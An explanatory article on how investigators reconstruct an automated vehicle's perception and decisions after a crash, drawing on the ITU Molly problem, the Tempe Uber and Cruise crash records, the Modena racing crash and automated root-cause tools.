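# Explaining an automated vehicle's decision after the fact: recovering its world model and checking it against the sensor record

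## What a driving system records, and what an explanation has to show

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. When a vehicle driven by such a system hits someone or breaks a traffic rule, investigators have no driver to question, so they try to work out from stored data what the sensors registered, which objects were in the software's model of the surroundings, and why the vehicle braked, steered or drove on. There are several methods for doing this, and researchers disagree about how much each one recovers.

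### The Molly problem

A thought experiment from 2020 reduces the task to a simple case. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a young girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. What should happen next?

The question came from a focus group on AI for driving at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications standards. According to AI for Good's *Self-driving cars*, Matthias Uhl and Sebastian Krügel of the Technical University of Munich built a survey around it with the Autonomous Drivers Alliance, whose founder, Bryn Balcombe, also chaired the focus group. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents Molly's case, which begins after the collision, as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which respondents choose whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit someone. Balcombe told Swissinfo, in *On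 the road to regulating self-driving cars*, that the group wanted people to think about how much an AI system must be able to explain, and that no standard then existed for detecting a collision with a pedestrian.

The public consultation ran from 11 to 20 October 2020. It put sixteen questions, most of them beginning "Would you expect…", and ten of them concerned what the software should "recall", which in practice means data that someone can retrieve afterwards. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), in its volume on practical demonstrators, gives these answers to the ten:

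| The software should recall… | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| the time of the collision | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| the location of the collision | 99% | n/a | 1% |
| when it identified the collision risk | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| whether it detected Molly | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| when it detected Molly | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| whether it detected her as a human | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| when it detected her as a human | 90% | 7% | 3% |
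| whether it took mitigating action | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| when it took mitigating action | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| what mitigating action it took | 96% | 3% | 1% |

Speed is missing from that table. In slides for a symposium on connected cars, Balcombe (2022) reported that 98% of respondents expected recall of the speed at the point of collision, and 88% wanted similar recall for near misses. Asked about prohibiting driving by software that lacked such recall, 72% were in favour, 15% were unsure and 12% were opposed.

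About 300 people had answered the survey by the time AI for Good held a panel on the results. They were members of the public who found the survey and chose to answer it, so the figures cannot represent the population of any country. This hardly matters for the time and place of the collision, since almost nobody disagreed. The result on prohibition is less certain and might well change with a sample of people less interested in the subject.

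All ten items in the table are facts that a well-kept log could establish, but they don't include why the vehicle hit Molly. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the volume on ethics and law, adds that question. It says the developer would have to establish if and when the vehicle observed Molly, if and when it classified her as a pedestrian, how it predicted her behaviour and how accurate the predictions were, which other risks and objects it was tracking, and why its behaviour ended in a collision. A log with good timestamps may be enough to establish everything on that list except the last item, which concerns a cause.

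### From sensor data to a command

How much a log can record depends on how the software works. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, and each part passes readable data to the next.

The driving software gets its input from sensors. Cameras produce grids of pixels. Lidar times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of points, each with a distance. Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. Motion sensors measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. The sensor record is the stored raw output of all these sensors, before the software interprets it.

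Perception groups the pixels and points that belong together, assigns each group a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and estimates its position and size. A tracker then matches detections from one frame to the next, gives each series an identity number and calculates the object's speed. If object 17 is 3.00 metres to the left of the vehicle's path in one frame and 2.86 metres a tenth of a second later, it is approaching the path at 1.4 metres per second, a walking pace. In parallel, localisation determines the vehicle's position on the road.

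Prediction extends each track into the future, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to object 17 continuing across the lane and 0.3 to it stopping at the edge. If it continues, it enters the vehicle's path in about two seconds. If the vehicle is 25 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), it arrives half a second later, when the pedestrian is about 60 centimetres inside the path. Planning compares candidate manoeuvres against these forecasts. A common method adds up weighted penalties for each candidate's collision risk, broken traffic rules and harsh movement, then selects the candidate with the lowest total. Control converts the selected path into a steering angle and a brake pressure.

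The world model is the system's internal representation of its surroundings at a given moment. It consists of objects and their classes, positions, speeds and predicted paths. In a modular system, it is a list that an engineer can read. The software can save that list many times a second, along with the candidate manoeuvres, the score given to each, the selected path and the command. Investigators had a log of this general kind for the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

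The ITU group tried to standardise part of it. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), the volume that specifies the data, has fields for each perceived object's identity, time of measurement, position, speed, acceleration, class and confidence, and for the vehicle's own heading, speed and rotation. It is meant for monitoring after the event. Time and horizontal position are compulsory for each object, but identity, speed, confidence and class are optional, so a log could comply without showing whether the software had classified Molly as a human. The pedestrian classes distinguish road workers and first responders from ordinary pedestrians but do not include children. The fields for perceived objects do not include a predicted path, although makers may extend the format. In September 2024, ITU's work programme still listed the protocol as "under study".

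*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of the research, argues that confidence should be a required field. To judge whether a vehicle had a good grasp of its surroundings, an investigator needs to know the confidence of the models that detected and tracked Molly, and the probability they gave to her next movements, such as speeding up. The planner should act differently on an entry reading "pedestrian" at 0.51 than on the same entry at 0.98.

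### Software without the readable steps

An end-to-end policy is a single network trained on large amounts of driving to map sensor input to a planned path or a control command. Training shapes everything between input and output. The intermediate results are activations, long arrays of numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. Engineers can store them, but no number is labeled "pedestrian", and the network may spread whatever it has computed about Molly over thousands of numbers. Such a system may still have a world model in the sense above, but it has no list of objects to log unless its designers also train it to output one.

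The ITU volume on ethics and law accepts that a vehicle may process its data in abstract digital forms, but assumes that it should be possible to reassemble them into a format people can interpret. For a modular system, this is largely a matter of decoding a file. The assumption may not hold for an end-to-end policy, because recovering interpretable data from one is a research problem with disputed results.

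A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end policy built on a language model, and it can output text as well as a planned path. A current example is Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super. According to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*, it has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 10 billion, and gives the downstream planner both paths and "chain-of-causation traces", a written line of reasoning. It also outputs decisions such as yielding, changing lanes or stopping. Written reasoning is as easy to store as an object list and far easier for a layperson to read. Nvidia intends developers to distil the large model into smaller ones for use in the vehicle, so after a crash any relevant text would come from the smaller model.

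Carmakers are moving in this direction, although the reports mostly cover production and plans. In May 2026, *XPENG Begins Mass Production Of Robotaxi In China* (Kamel, 2026) reported that the Chinese manufacturer XPeng had built its first mass-produced robotaxi around an end-to-end model named VLA 2.0, with cameras and no lidar. The company claims a response time under 80 milliseconds. techAU's *XPENG's first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line* attributes that speed to the removal of a language-translation step found in older designs. If that description is right, a model called "vision-language-action" can still produce no text between camera images and driving commands for an investigator to read. XPeng received a permit for road tests in January 2026 and planned pilot operations for the second half of the year.

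In October 2026, Lambert (2026) reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe, built by the carmaker Lucid. The work starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027. None of these announcements describes a driverless service that already carries the public on such a model, and none indicates what share of existing robotaxis run on one. But they make it likely that investigators will soon meet vehicles whose software has no built-in object list.

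Nvidia's release also shows how the term "world model" can cause confusion. Alongside its driving model, the company offers OmniDreams, which Verdict calls a generative world model. Such models predict future scenes or sensor data, and OmniDreams produces photorealistic scenes in which developers train and test driving software. A generative world model can help test what a vehicle would have done in a slightly different street, but it does not contain the world model the vehicle had at the time of a crash, which is the one investigators need.

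### Three comparisons

"The vehicle perceived Molly" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that light reflected from her reached a camera and altered some pixels, or that the software turned those pixels into an object with a class and a position. The software can easily misinterpret what the camera recorded correctly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a speed-limit sign partly covered by muddy rain. The camera records the muddy sign accurately, but the driver-assistance system reads a 3 as an 8, and the vehicle speeds up.

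An investigation therefore makes three comparisons among four things: the street, the sensor record, the world model and the action. Evidence about the street has to come from an outside record, meaning one that the automated driving system did not produce, such as a street camera's footage, data from another car's crash recorder or measurements at the scene. In the invented examples that follow, the vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and needs about 13 metres to stop. It covers 5 metres during a half-second delay and a little over 8 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared.

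An investigator can compare the outside record with the sensor record to check whether the sensors captured what was there. On a shop's security video, Molly steps into the road when the vehicle is 25 metres away. In the vehicle's camera images, the low sun has washed out that part of the street, and the first pixels that could belong to her appear at 9 metres, too close for the vehicle to stop in time. Its software may have handled every image correctly. With only the vehicle's data, the investigator would have concluded that Molly ran out at the last moment.

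Comparing the sensor record with the world model tests whether the software represented what the sensors had captured. This time the images clearly show a girl at 25 metres, but the object list for the same instant contains only a parked van, slightly longer than it should be because perception has merged Molly with its rear end. The perception software needs fixing, and a better camera would not help. Investigators can make this comparison only if the raw images survive. The ITU specification deliberately leaves them out and records what perception produced instead, to limit storage and bandwidth.

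How an investigator can check the object list also depends on whether the vehicle has only cameras or a mix of sensors. Lidar measures the distance to each point, so the investigator can compare the listed positions with those measurements. With cameras alone, the sensor record has no direct distance measurements, and the investigator has to reconstruct distance from the images, much as the software did.

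Comparing the world model with the vehicle's action shows whether the decision was based on that model. Suppose the object list is also correct. At 25 metres it contains a pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.94 and a predicted path across the lane, but the vehicle drives on. A fault has stalled the link between perception and planning, so the planner is still using a list from two seconds earlier, before Molly stepped out. By the time the new list reaches the planner, the vehicle is 5 metres away. Someone who found "pedestrian, 0.94" in the log would naturally assume that the planner had received this entry and continued anyway, when in fact the entry had no influence on the plan.

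A successful manoeuvre can be misread in the same way. If the vehicle brakes when the list contains both a pedestrian and a lorry on a converging course, the list alone does not show which of them mattered. Finding out takes a counterfactual test, in which one element of the input or the internal state is changed to see whether the decision changes. One way to run the test is to replay the recorded sensor data through the driving software with that element altered.

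### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what produced the decision, and plausible if it fits what people can see and expect, regardless of what the software did. Most of the difficulty concerns post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the event by a method that played no part in the decision.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) reports trials of a real vehicle on closed ground with a safety driver. The vehicle kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. An explanation network called CW-Net indicated that the reason was instead its closeness to another vehicle. When the driver engaged self-driving away from the parked vehicles, the activation of that concept fell and the vehicle moved off. This favours CW-Net's reason over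 the driver's, although starting from a different spot changes more than one thing. Removing only the parked vehicles would have been a cleaner test.

In another trial, the driver blamed a traffic cone, but the explanation suggested that the software had registered a stopped vehicle where there was none. The driver's guess was sensible, and no bystander or street camera could have corrected it, because the supposed cause existed only inside the software.

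*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes a log for the Molly problem that pairs the vehicle's actions with explanations, so that investigators can check whether the vehicle kept to the speed limit, detected the pedestrian, braked just before the impact, and alerted the emergency services afterwards. The paper specifies that the log must be accurate. Accuracy matters because a log of merely plausible explanations would be worse than a log of bare measurements if readers took the explanations for the causes of the vehicle's actions.

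How much a faithful explanation matters depends on who uses it. Engineers need it most directly, because they will repair the wrong part if they are given the wrong cause. In its volume on ethics and law, ITU gives the example of a faulty sensor. The manufacturer must find out whether the sensor malfunctioned or whether it used the sensor incorrectly. If the sensor malfunctioned, the supplier must look for a defect in production or software. Safety investigators want to know the cause so that they can prevent the same failure in other vehicles, including those of other makers. They may also need to examine how the company tested and approved the system.

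Courts ask who is responsible, and a technical cause only partly answers that question. ITU considers it wrong to hold an individual programmer responsible for the collision unless the programmer acted with malice, even if investigators could trace it to that person's code. Victims and their families may want an account of what happened for its own sake, but they can receive compensation without one. Under the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, an injured person can claim through insurance without bringing a product liability case against the manufacturer.

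The developer usually holds the data and has an interest in how the events are explained. ITU cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning. In its statement on its settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing attributed the matter to two former employees who had failed to inform the regulator. A House of Representatives committee that examined the same events found production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment across the company.

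## The view that logged internal states already explain the decision

When a modular system saves its world model as it drives, an investigator can read that model directly from the log. People who hold this view see no need for a separate method of explanation, because the log already contains the objects, classes and predicted paths the software acted on.

Their strongest argument concerns how the modules communicate. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement in industrial systems such as Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in which each module publishes its results as messages that other modules read. If these messages are the planner's only source of information about the street, a complete record of the ones it received contains every fact about the street that could have influenced the plan. The planner's rules are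 often ordinary code, so an investigator who has the messages and the rules can work out why each plan followed from the one before.

### The log of the Tempe crash

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much logged internal states can explain. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with an experimental automated driving system, which was engaged, and a test operator sat in the driver's seat.

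The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published what the system had recorded. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the timeline and the design rules behind it. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the speeds to a tenth of a mile per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
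|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
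| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | along the SUV's own lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | unchanged |

Two design rules explain the last column. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could project a path across the road from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

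The second rule, which discarded an object's previous positions whenever its class changed, contributed most to the failed prediction. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified Herzberg from "other" to "vehicle", discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had recorded enough new positions to predict a vehicle driving along the left lane. Then the class changed again, and the software discarded those positions too. She was walking steadily from left to right, but the software never kept enough of her positions to predict that she would enter the SUV's lane.

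At 1.5 seconds she was partly in that lane, again classified as a static "other", and the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later the software changed her class back to "bicycle", and the rule about goals produced a path along the SUV's own lane. The software thus registered the danger through another wrong prediction, that she was a cyclist who would ride ahead of the SUV.

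By then, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The system declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) above 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision. The system was designed in that case to sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually, without braking at maximum force to reduce the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

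This is an explanation as well as a chronology. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her earlier positions each time. Without them, it predicted paths that stayed clear of the SUV, so it did not recognize the emergency until the permitted braking was no longer enough. Each step has a logged state and a known rule that produces the next one. The rules also indicate that if the software had kept her positions through each change of class, it would have had several seconds of sideways movement to use in its predictions.

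The log also shows why the SUV slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph as it approached the pedestrian. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, following a plan that the software had generated 3.6 seconds before impact. A witness might have mistaken this for a reaction to the pedestrian.

However, the log covers only the software's part in the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it traced several contributing factors to Uber's weak safety culture. It learned about the distraction from an inward-facing camera and a video-streaming service's records.

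### Checking the log by arithmetic

The logged speeds allow a check on the claim that the SUV could no longer stop within its limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At constant speed it would have covered 23.2 metres before impact, or about 22.3 metres allowing for the recorded slowing. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* requires a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), which is 8.0 metres per second squared for the longer distance and 8.4 for the shorter. Both are above the limit of 7, so the log is consistent with the design rule.

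The jerk limit was even more restrictive. At the permitted rate, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left. Even if the system had begun braking at once under that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. Removing the one-second suppression would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit.

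Running the same calculation backwards gives the last moment at which the SUV could have stopped. Within both limits it needed about 42 metres, which puts that moment about 2.2 seconds before impact. The latest entry before then shows a bicycle travelling along the next lane. To stop in time, the software therefore needed a correct prediction about a second before it registered any emergency. The discarded tracking history matters more in this calculation than the suppression, which has attracted a lot of attention because it sounds reckless.

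The SUV could brake harder than its software allowed. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. If full braking had begun at 1.2 seconds, the SUV would have stopped from 19.3 metres per second in 20.7 metres, just short of her.

### Running the crash again with other software

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the suppression, allowed hard braking even when braking could only reduce the impact, and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. When NTSB asked what difference these changes would have made, Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds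 before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

These figures agree with the log, which also puts the SUV about 88 metres away at that time. Stopping from there requires a deceleration of only about 2.3 metres per second squared, which is ordinary braking. If the new software was working from the original sensor record, the sensors had captured enough to identify a pedestrian in good time, and the failure occurred when the older software interpreted the data.

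It is less clear whether the simulation used that record. The automation report describes a simulation "of the sensor data from the crash", but according to the final report, Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, with the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. A reconstructed scene may be easier to interpret than the original lidar points and night-time images. If so, the 88 metres would partly reflect the quality of the reconstruction.

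The run cannot show which change made the difference. The September version included all the changes above and others the NTSB did not list, and the classifier may have improved for reasons unrelated to the crash. To test the causal chain in the log, Uber would have had to run the March software on the original data with only one rule changed, such as the one that discarded the history. Uber also ran the simulation and reported the result itself, six months after the crash, and its engineers knew the details of the crash. This doesn't make the result false, but it is weaker evidence than a run by someone else.

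The SUV's factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated how it would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The NTSB reports that the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the SUV avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

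The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, and the manufacturer was evaluating its own product. The pedestrian function was specified only up to 43 mph, almost exactly the SUV's speed. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, gives the result some independent support. On a closed course, a standard car of the same model either stopped in time for a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. These tests don't show why Uber's software failed to recognise Herzberg, but they suggest that a system with different braking rules could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, even if it had reacted almost as late.

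### What the Tempe record leaves open

The log shows that the software changed its classification of Herzberg many times, but not why. This is the most serious gap in the explanation, because every later step depends on those changes. Her dark clothing, the bicycle at her side and the street lighting are plausible reasons, but the published table gives no evidence for one over another.

NTSB does not give a consistent answer either. In one passage it says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. But in its analysis it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second account fits the design rules better, because the lack of a goal would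 explain why the system predicted no path for her but not why it classified a pedestrian as a vehicle. To settle the matter, investigators would need the classifier's inputs and intermediate results, or a test of how the system classified her with the bicycle removed from the sensor data.

Another weakness is that the information came from Uber. NTSB says it received a summary of the relevant data and, at its request, a playback of sensor and vehicle information, from which its investigators built the timeline. The final report also refers to a comprehensive dataset from Uber covering the whole trip. The three named members of the group responsible for the automation report were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving group and an adviser from Volvo.

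Investigators could check Uber's data on the vehicle's own motion against control modules that Volvo had built into the SUV, and the two sets were consistent. The modules held nothing on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg or where it predicted she would go. There is no sign that Uber altered anything, and much of what it handed over damaged the company. But the investigation depended on Uber's cooperation, and this kind of dependence became a public controversy after the Cruise crash in San Francisco in 2023.

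Even the vehicle's actions are uncertain in the last fifth of a second. Because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The recorded speed drops from 40.5 to 39.0 mph in that interval, faster than in the preceding second, so something was probably slowing the SUV harder. Both speeds are rounded, so they are not enough to determine whether the cause was the slowdown plan or the approaching turn.

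### The Modena crash, explained by its developers

Logs can explain more when the investigators also have all the code and no classifier is involved. In May 2019 a driverless racing car with nobody aboard left the track at Modena, Italy, during a qualifying session and hit a tyre barrier at about 60 km/h. A team at the Technical University of Munich had developed its software, and Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues (2019) published the team's own analysis in *Autonomous Driving*. They had found almost no detailed accounts of why driving software fails, and proposed that such accounts follow a standard order, first describing the vehicle and its software, then setting out the events step by step, and finally identifying the part that failed and discussing how to prevent a recurrence.

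The data on the car survived, and the team used them to exclude a broken sensor, faulty signals and a runtime error. The fault turned out to be in the planner's calculation of speed. A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which braking and cornering share. The planner represented this with the condition

(braking ÷ maximum braking)^*b* + (cornering ÷ maximum cornering)^*b* ≤ 1,

where both quantities are accelerations and *b* lies between 1 and 2. The engineers multiplied the two maxima by a scale factor, which they set for each lap. It was 0.925 for the fast third lap and 0.8 for the fourth, when the car was supposed to cool down.

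They meant the factor to change at the start/finish line, but the software changed it where its map of the track ended. At Modena the map ended about 170 metres beyond the line, much closer to the first corner. The car therefore started down the straight with the fast lap's factor still active, then had to brake for that corner with a lower permitted maximum.

A small reduction in the maximum can greatly reduce the braking available. Suppose *b* = 2 and cornering uses 80% of the third lap's maximum. That leaves 60% for braking, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Lowering the factor from 0.925 to 0.8 reduces the maximum by about 14%, but the same cornering then leaves only 33% of the old maximum for braking. In the crash, the planner stopped requesting deceleration at around 100 km/h, although the car had slowed to 65 km/h on the previous lap. The planner had calculated that no grip was left for braking,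 when the tyres still had some. As a result, the car was going too fast for the corner even by the tyres' real limits, and it slid wide into the gravel.

A fallback also failed. The planner always supplied an emergency path for stopping the car, but a quick fix at an earlier event in Spain had applied the scale factor to this path too. More importantly, the controller switched to the emergency path only when the car was 3 metres off its intended line, which was too late to stop even with the full maxima. The team later halved that distance, removed the scale factor from the emergency path and moved the switching point to the real start/finish line.

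Nothing in this account is an unexplained output like Herzberg's class, because engineers had chosen or written the map, the factor and the formula, and could inspect each of them. But the log was not enough. Betz and colleagues say they would have concentrated on the software and missed some of the connections if they had not first studied the track, and the gap of 170 metres only appears when the map is compared with the real line. Their choice of the speed calculation as the "root cause" is also partly a judgement, since the misplaced switching point and the late fallback contributed to the crash. The developers were investigating their own work, but their account is credible because they published errors that were embarrassing to them.

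### Searching recordings automatically

Developers who run thousands of simulated tests cannot study every crash this closely. ACAV, a tool by Sun and colleagues, automates part of the work for Apollo. It divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes each by the road layout, the nearby road users and the current driving decision. It then discards stretches unrelated to the accident. In one example, this reduced 17 seconds of recording to 4. Across 110 recordings, it removed 62% of the frames before the crash and kept 94% of the frames needed for the later analysis.

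For the remaining frames, ACAV compares what the software predicted with what happened next. On a graph of time and distance along the planned route, the planned speed appears as a curve, and another road user appears as a block showing which stretch of road it will occupy and when. A plan is free of collisions if the curve avoids every block. ACAV draws the blocks once from the software's predictions and again from the road users' actual movements later in the recording.

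ACAV then checks possible causes in order. If the software had marked the other road user to be ignored, the cause is a wrong priority. If the curve avoids the predicted block but crosses the real one, the software predicted the wrong path. If the prediction was right, ACAV checks for a bad manoeuvre, such as overtaking at a junction, and then for an unsafe speed. If the plan was sound but the car did not follow it, the cause is a loss of control. ACAV would probably attribute the Tempe crash to a wrong path prediction, since Herzberg's later positions did not match the static and left-lane predictions. It would not explain why the software changed her classification.

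ACAV found at least one of these causes in 103 of the 110 accidents (93.64%). The seven it missed were minor scrapes. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because all the accidents took place in simulated rain or snow and ACAV found "out of control" in all 103, which does little to distinguish one accident from another. The more specific causes were unsafe speed in 67 recordings, wrong path prediction in 51, wrong priority in 26 and a bad manoeuvre in 17. Some accidents had more than one of these causes.

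A second experiment is better evidence because the right answers were known in advance. Sun and colleagues inserted eight kinds of fault into Apollo and collected 1,206 accident recordings. ACAV was correct in 96.44% of the recordings with prediction faults and 85.73% of those with planning faults. Most errors involved several causes occurring together. The researchers acknowledge that inserted faults differ from those in real software.

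The results also depend heavily on what the log contains. ACAV has no category for perception errors, so it cannot report that the software missed a pedestrian entirely. On Autoware, another open-source system, it could not detect wrong priorities or bad manoeuvres because Autoware's messages lacked the necessary fields.

Several later tools are designed to establish causes more firmly or in more detail. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reruns an accident with altered software settings and physical conditions to find a change that prevents it. *MoDitector* (2025) needs only one run, in which it applies a separate check to each module's output. Both look for the module at fault, which may be too simple. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that errors spread from one module to the next, and that current tools for finding causes assume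 a single faulty module. In the Tempe crash, the classifier, the path prediction and the braking rules all contributed, so it does not fit that assumption well.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces faults from the module down to the code, using language models to compare the software's intended behavior, as described in its design documents, with what its code does. One example is a real Apollo bug that prevented the car from overtaking an almost stationary vehicle. The log would show that the software had predicted the wrong path for that vehicle, but not where the fault was in the prediction module's more than 29,000 lines of code. The fault was a single filter condition that removed correct paths from the candidates. The tool placed the faulty section of code among its top five suggestions for 77.8% of the real bugs tested.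 Where the documents are incomplete, however, the language model has to infer what the designers intended, and a wrong inference could make correct code look faulty.

Most of this work uses simulated driving. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied incidents involving Volvo's driverless haulage trucks in simulation, on test tracks and at customer sites. Without replay, they relied on the recording, the code and a brief report that might give the wrong time or suggest the wrong cause. Several language-model agents analysed each incident separately, then combined their hypotheses. Their top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of 12 test cases, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same tools.

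Two human experts then compared the explanations with the known repairs. One expert accepted one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in four. In three cases the agents had found the right file, but neither expert accepted the agents' explanation of what had gone wrong.

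## The view that the vehicle's account must be checked against outside records

Investigators could read the Tempe log as a series of errors because they already knew that a woman had been pushing a bicycle across the road. The changing classifications might have looked suspicious on their own, but a steady mistake would have looked like normal operation. This is why many safety engineers and crash investigators will not rely on a vehicle's own account. In the example of Molly merged with a parked van, all the log entries would agree. The logged confidence is little help, since it comes from the software that made the mistake.

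A log that nobody has tampered with can exactly record what the software computed and still be wrong about what happened on the street. To find such errors, someone has to check the log against the sensor record and outside records.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing Market Street in San Francisco with nobody aboard. A Nissan with a human driver was beside it in the lane to the left. A pedestrian who had entered the far crosswalk against the signal crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which also hit her and ran over her with its left front wheel. The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. The pedestrian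 survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two reports. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a plain reading of the reports misses important connections between events.

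The table sets the sensor record beside the world model. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Sensor record | World model |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | the Nissan approaching the pedestrian in the next lane | both correctly tracked, on predicted paths consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | a camera frame of the Nissan hitting her | a pedestrian moving at 2.6 mph; neither she nor the Nissan expected in the robotaxi's path |
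| −2.0 | the Nissan carrying her forward | tracking dropped, then intermittent |
| −0.78 | the pedestrian landing in the robotaxi's lane | no steady track of her |
| −0.3 | the pedestrian on the road ahead | last correct classification; after that, an unknown object and "occupied space" |
| 0 | contact with the front bumper | a collision at the side |
| 1.8 to 8.8 | her feet and lower legs in the left wide-angle camera's view | legs briefly detected, never classified or tracked |

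The world model was accurate at −4.8 seconds. According to Exponent, the software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would conflict with the robotaxi's planned path, but not whether they might hit each other. The log therefore contains two correct predictions but no warning, and an investigator has to notice that the two paths meet.

The later errors concern the pedestrian's location. After the Nissan hit her, the software could not track her reliably, and Koopman describes this as "forgetting" a pedestrian who had been a few feet away. The robotaxi eventually braked because it detected something ahead, but it did not identify that object as the woman it had been tracking for more than 35 seconds.

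Mistaking the collision for a side impact had the worst consequences. The software located a collision by the object's last tracked position. At the last tracked moment, the lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the robotaxi. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop and the robotaxi moved off again.

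The vehicle stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the system into a degraded state. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have kept moving for up to 100 feet.

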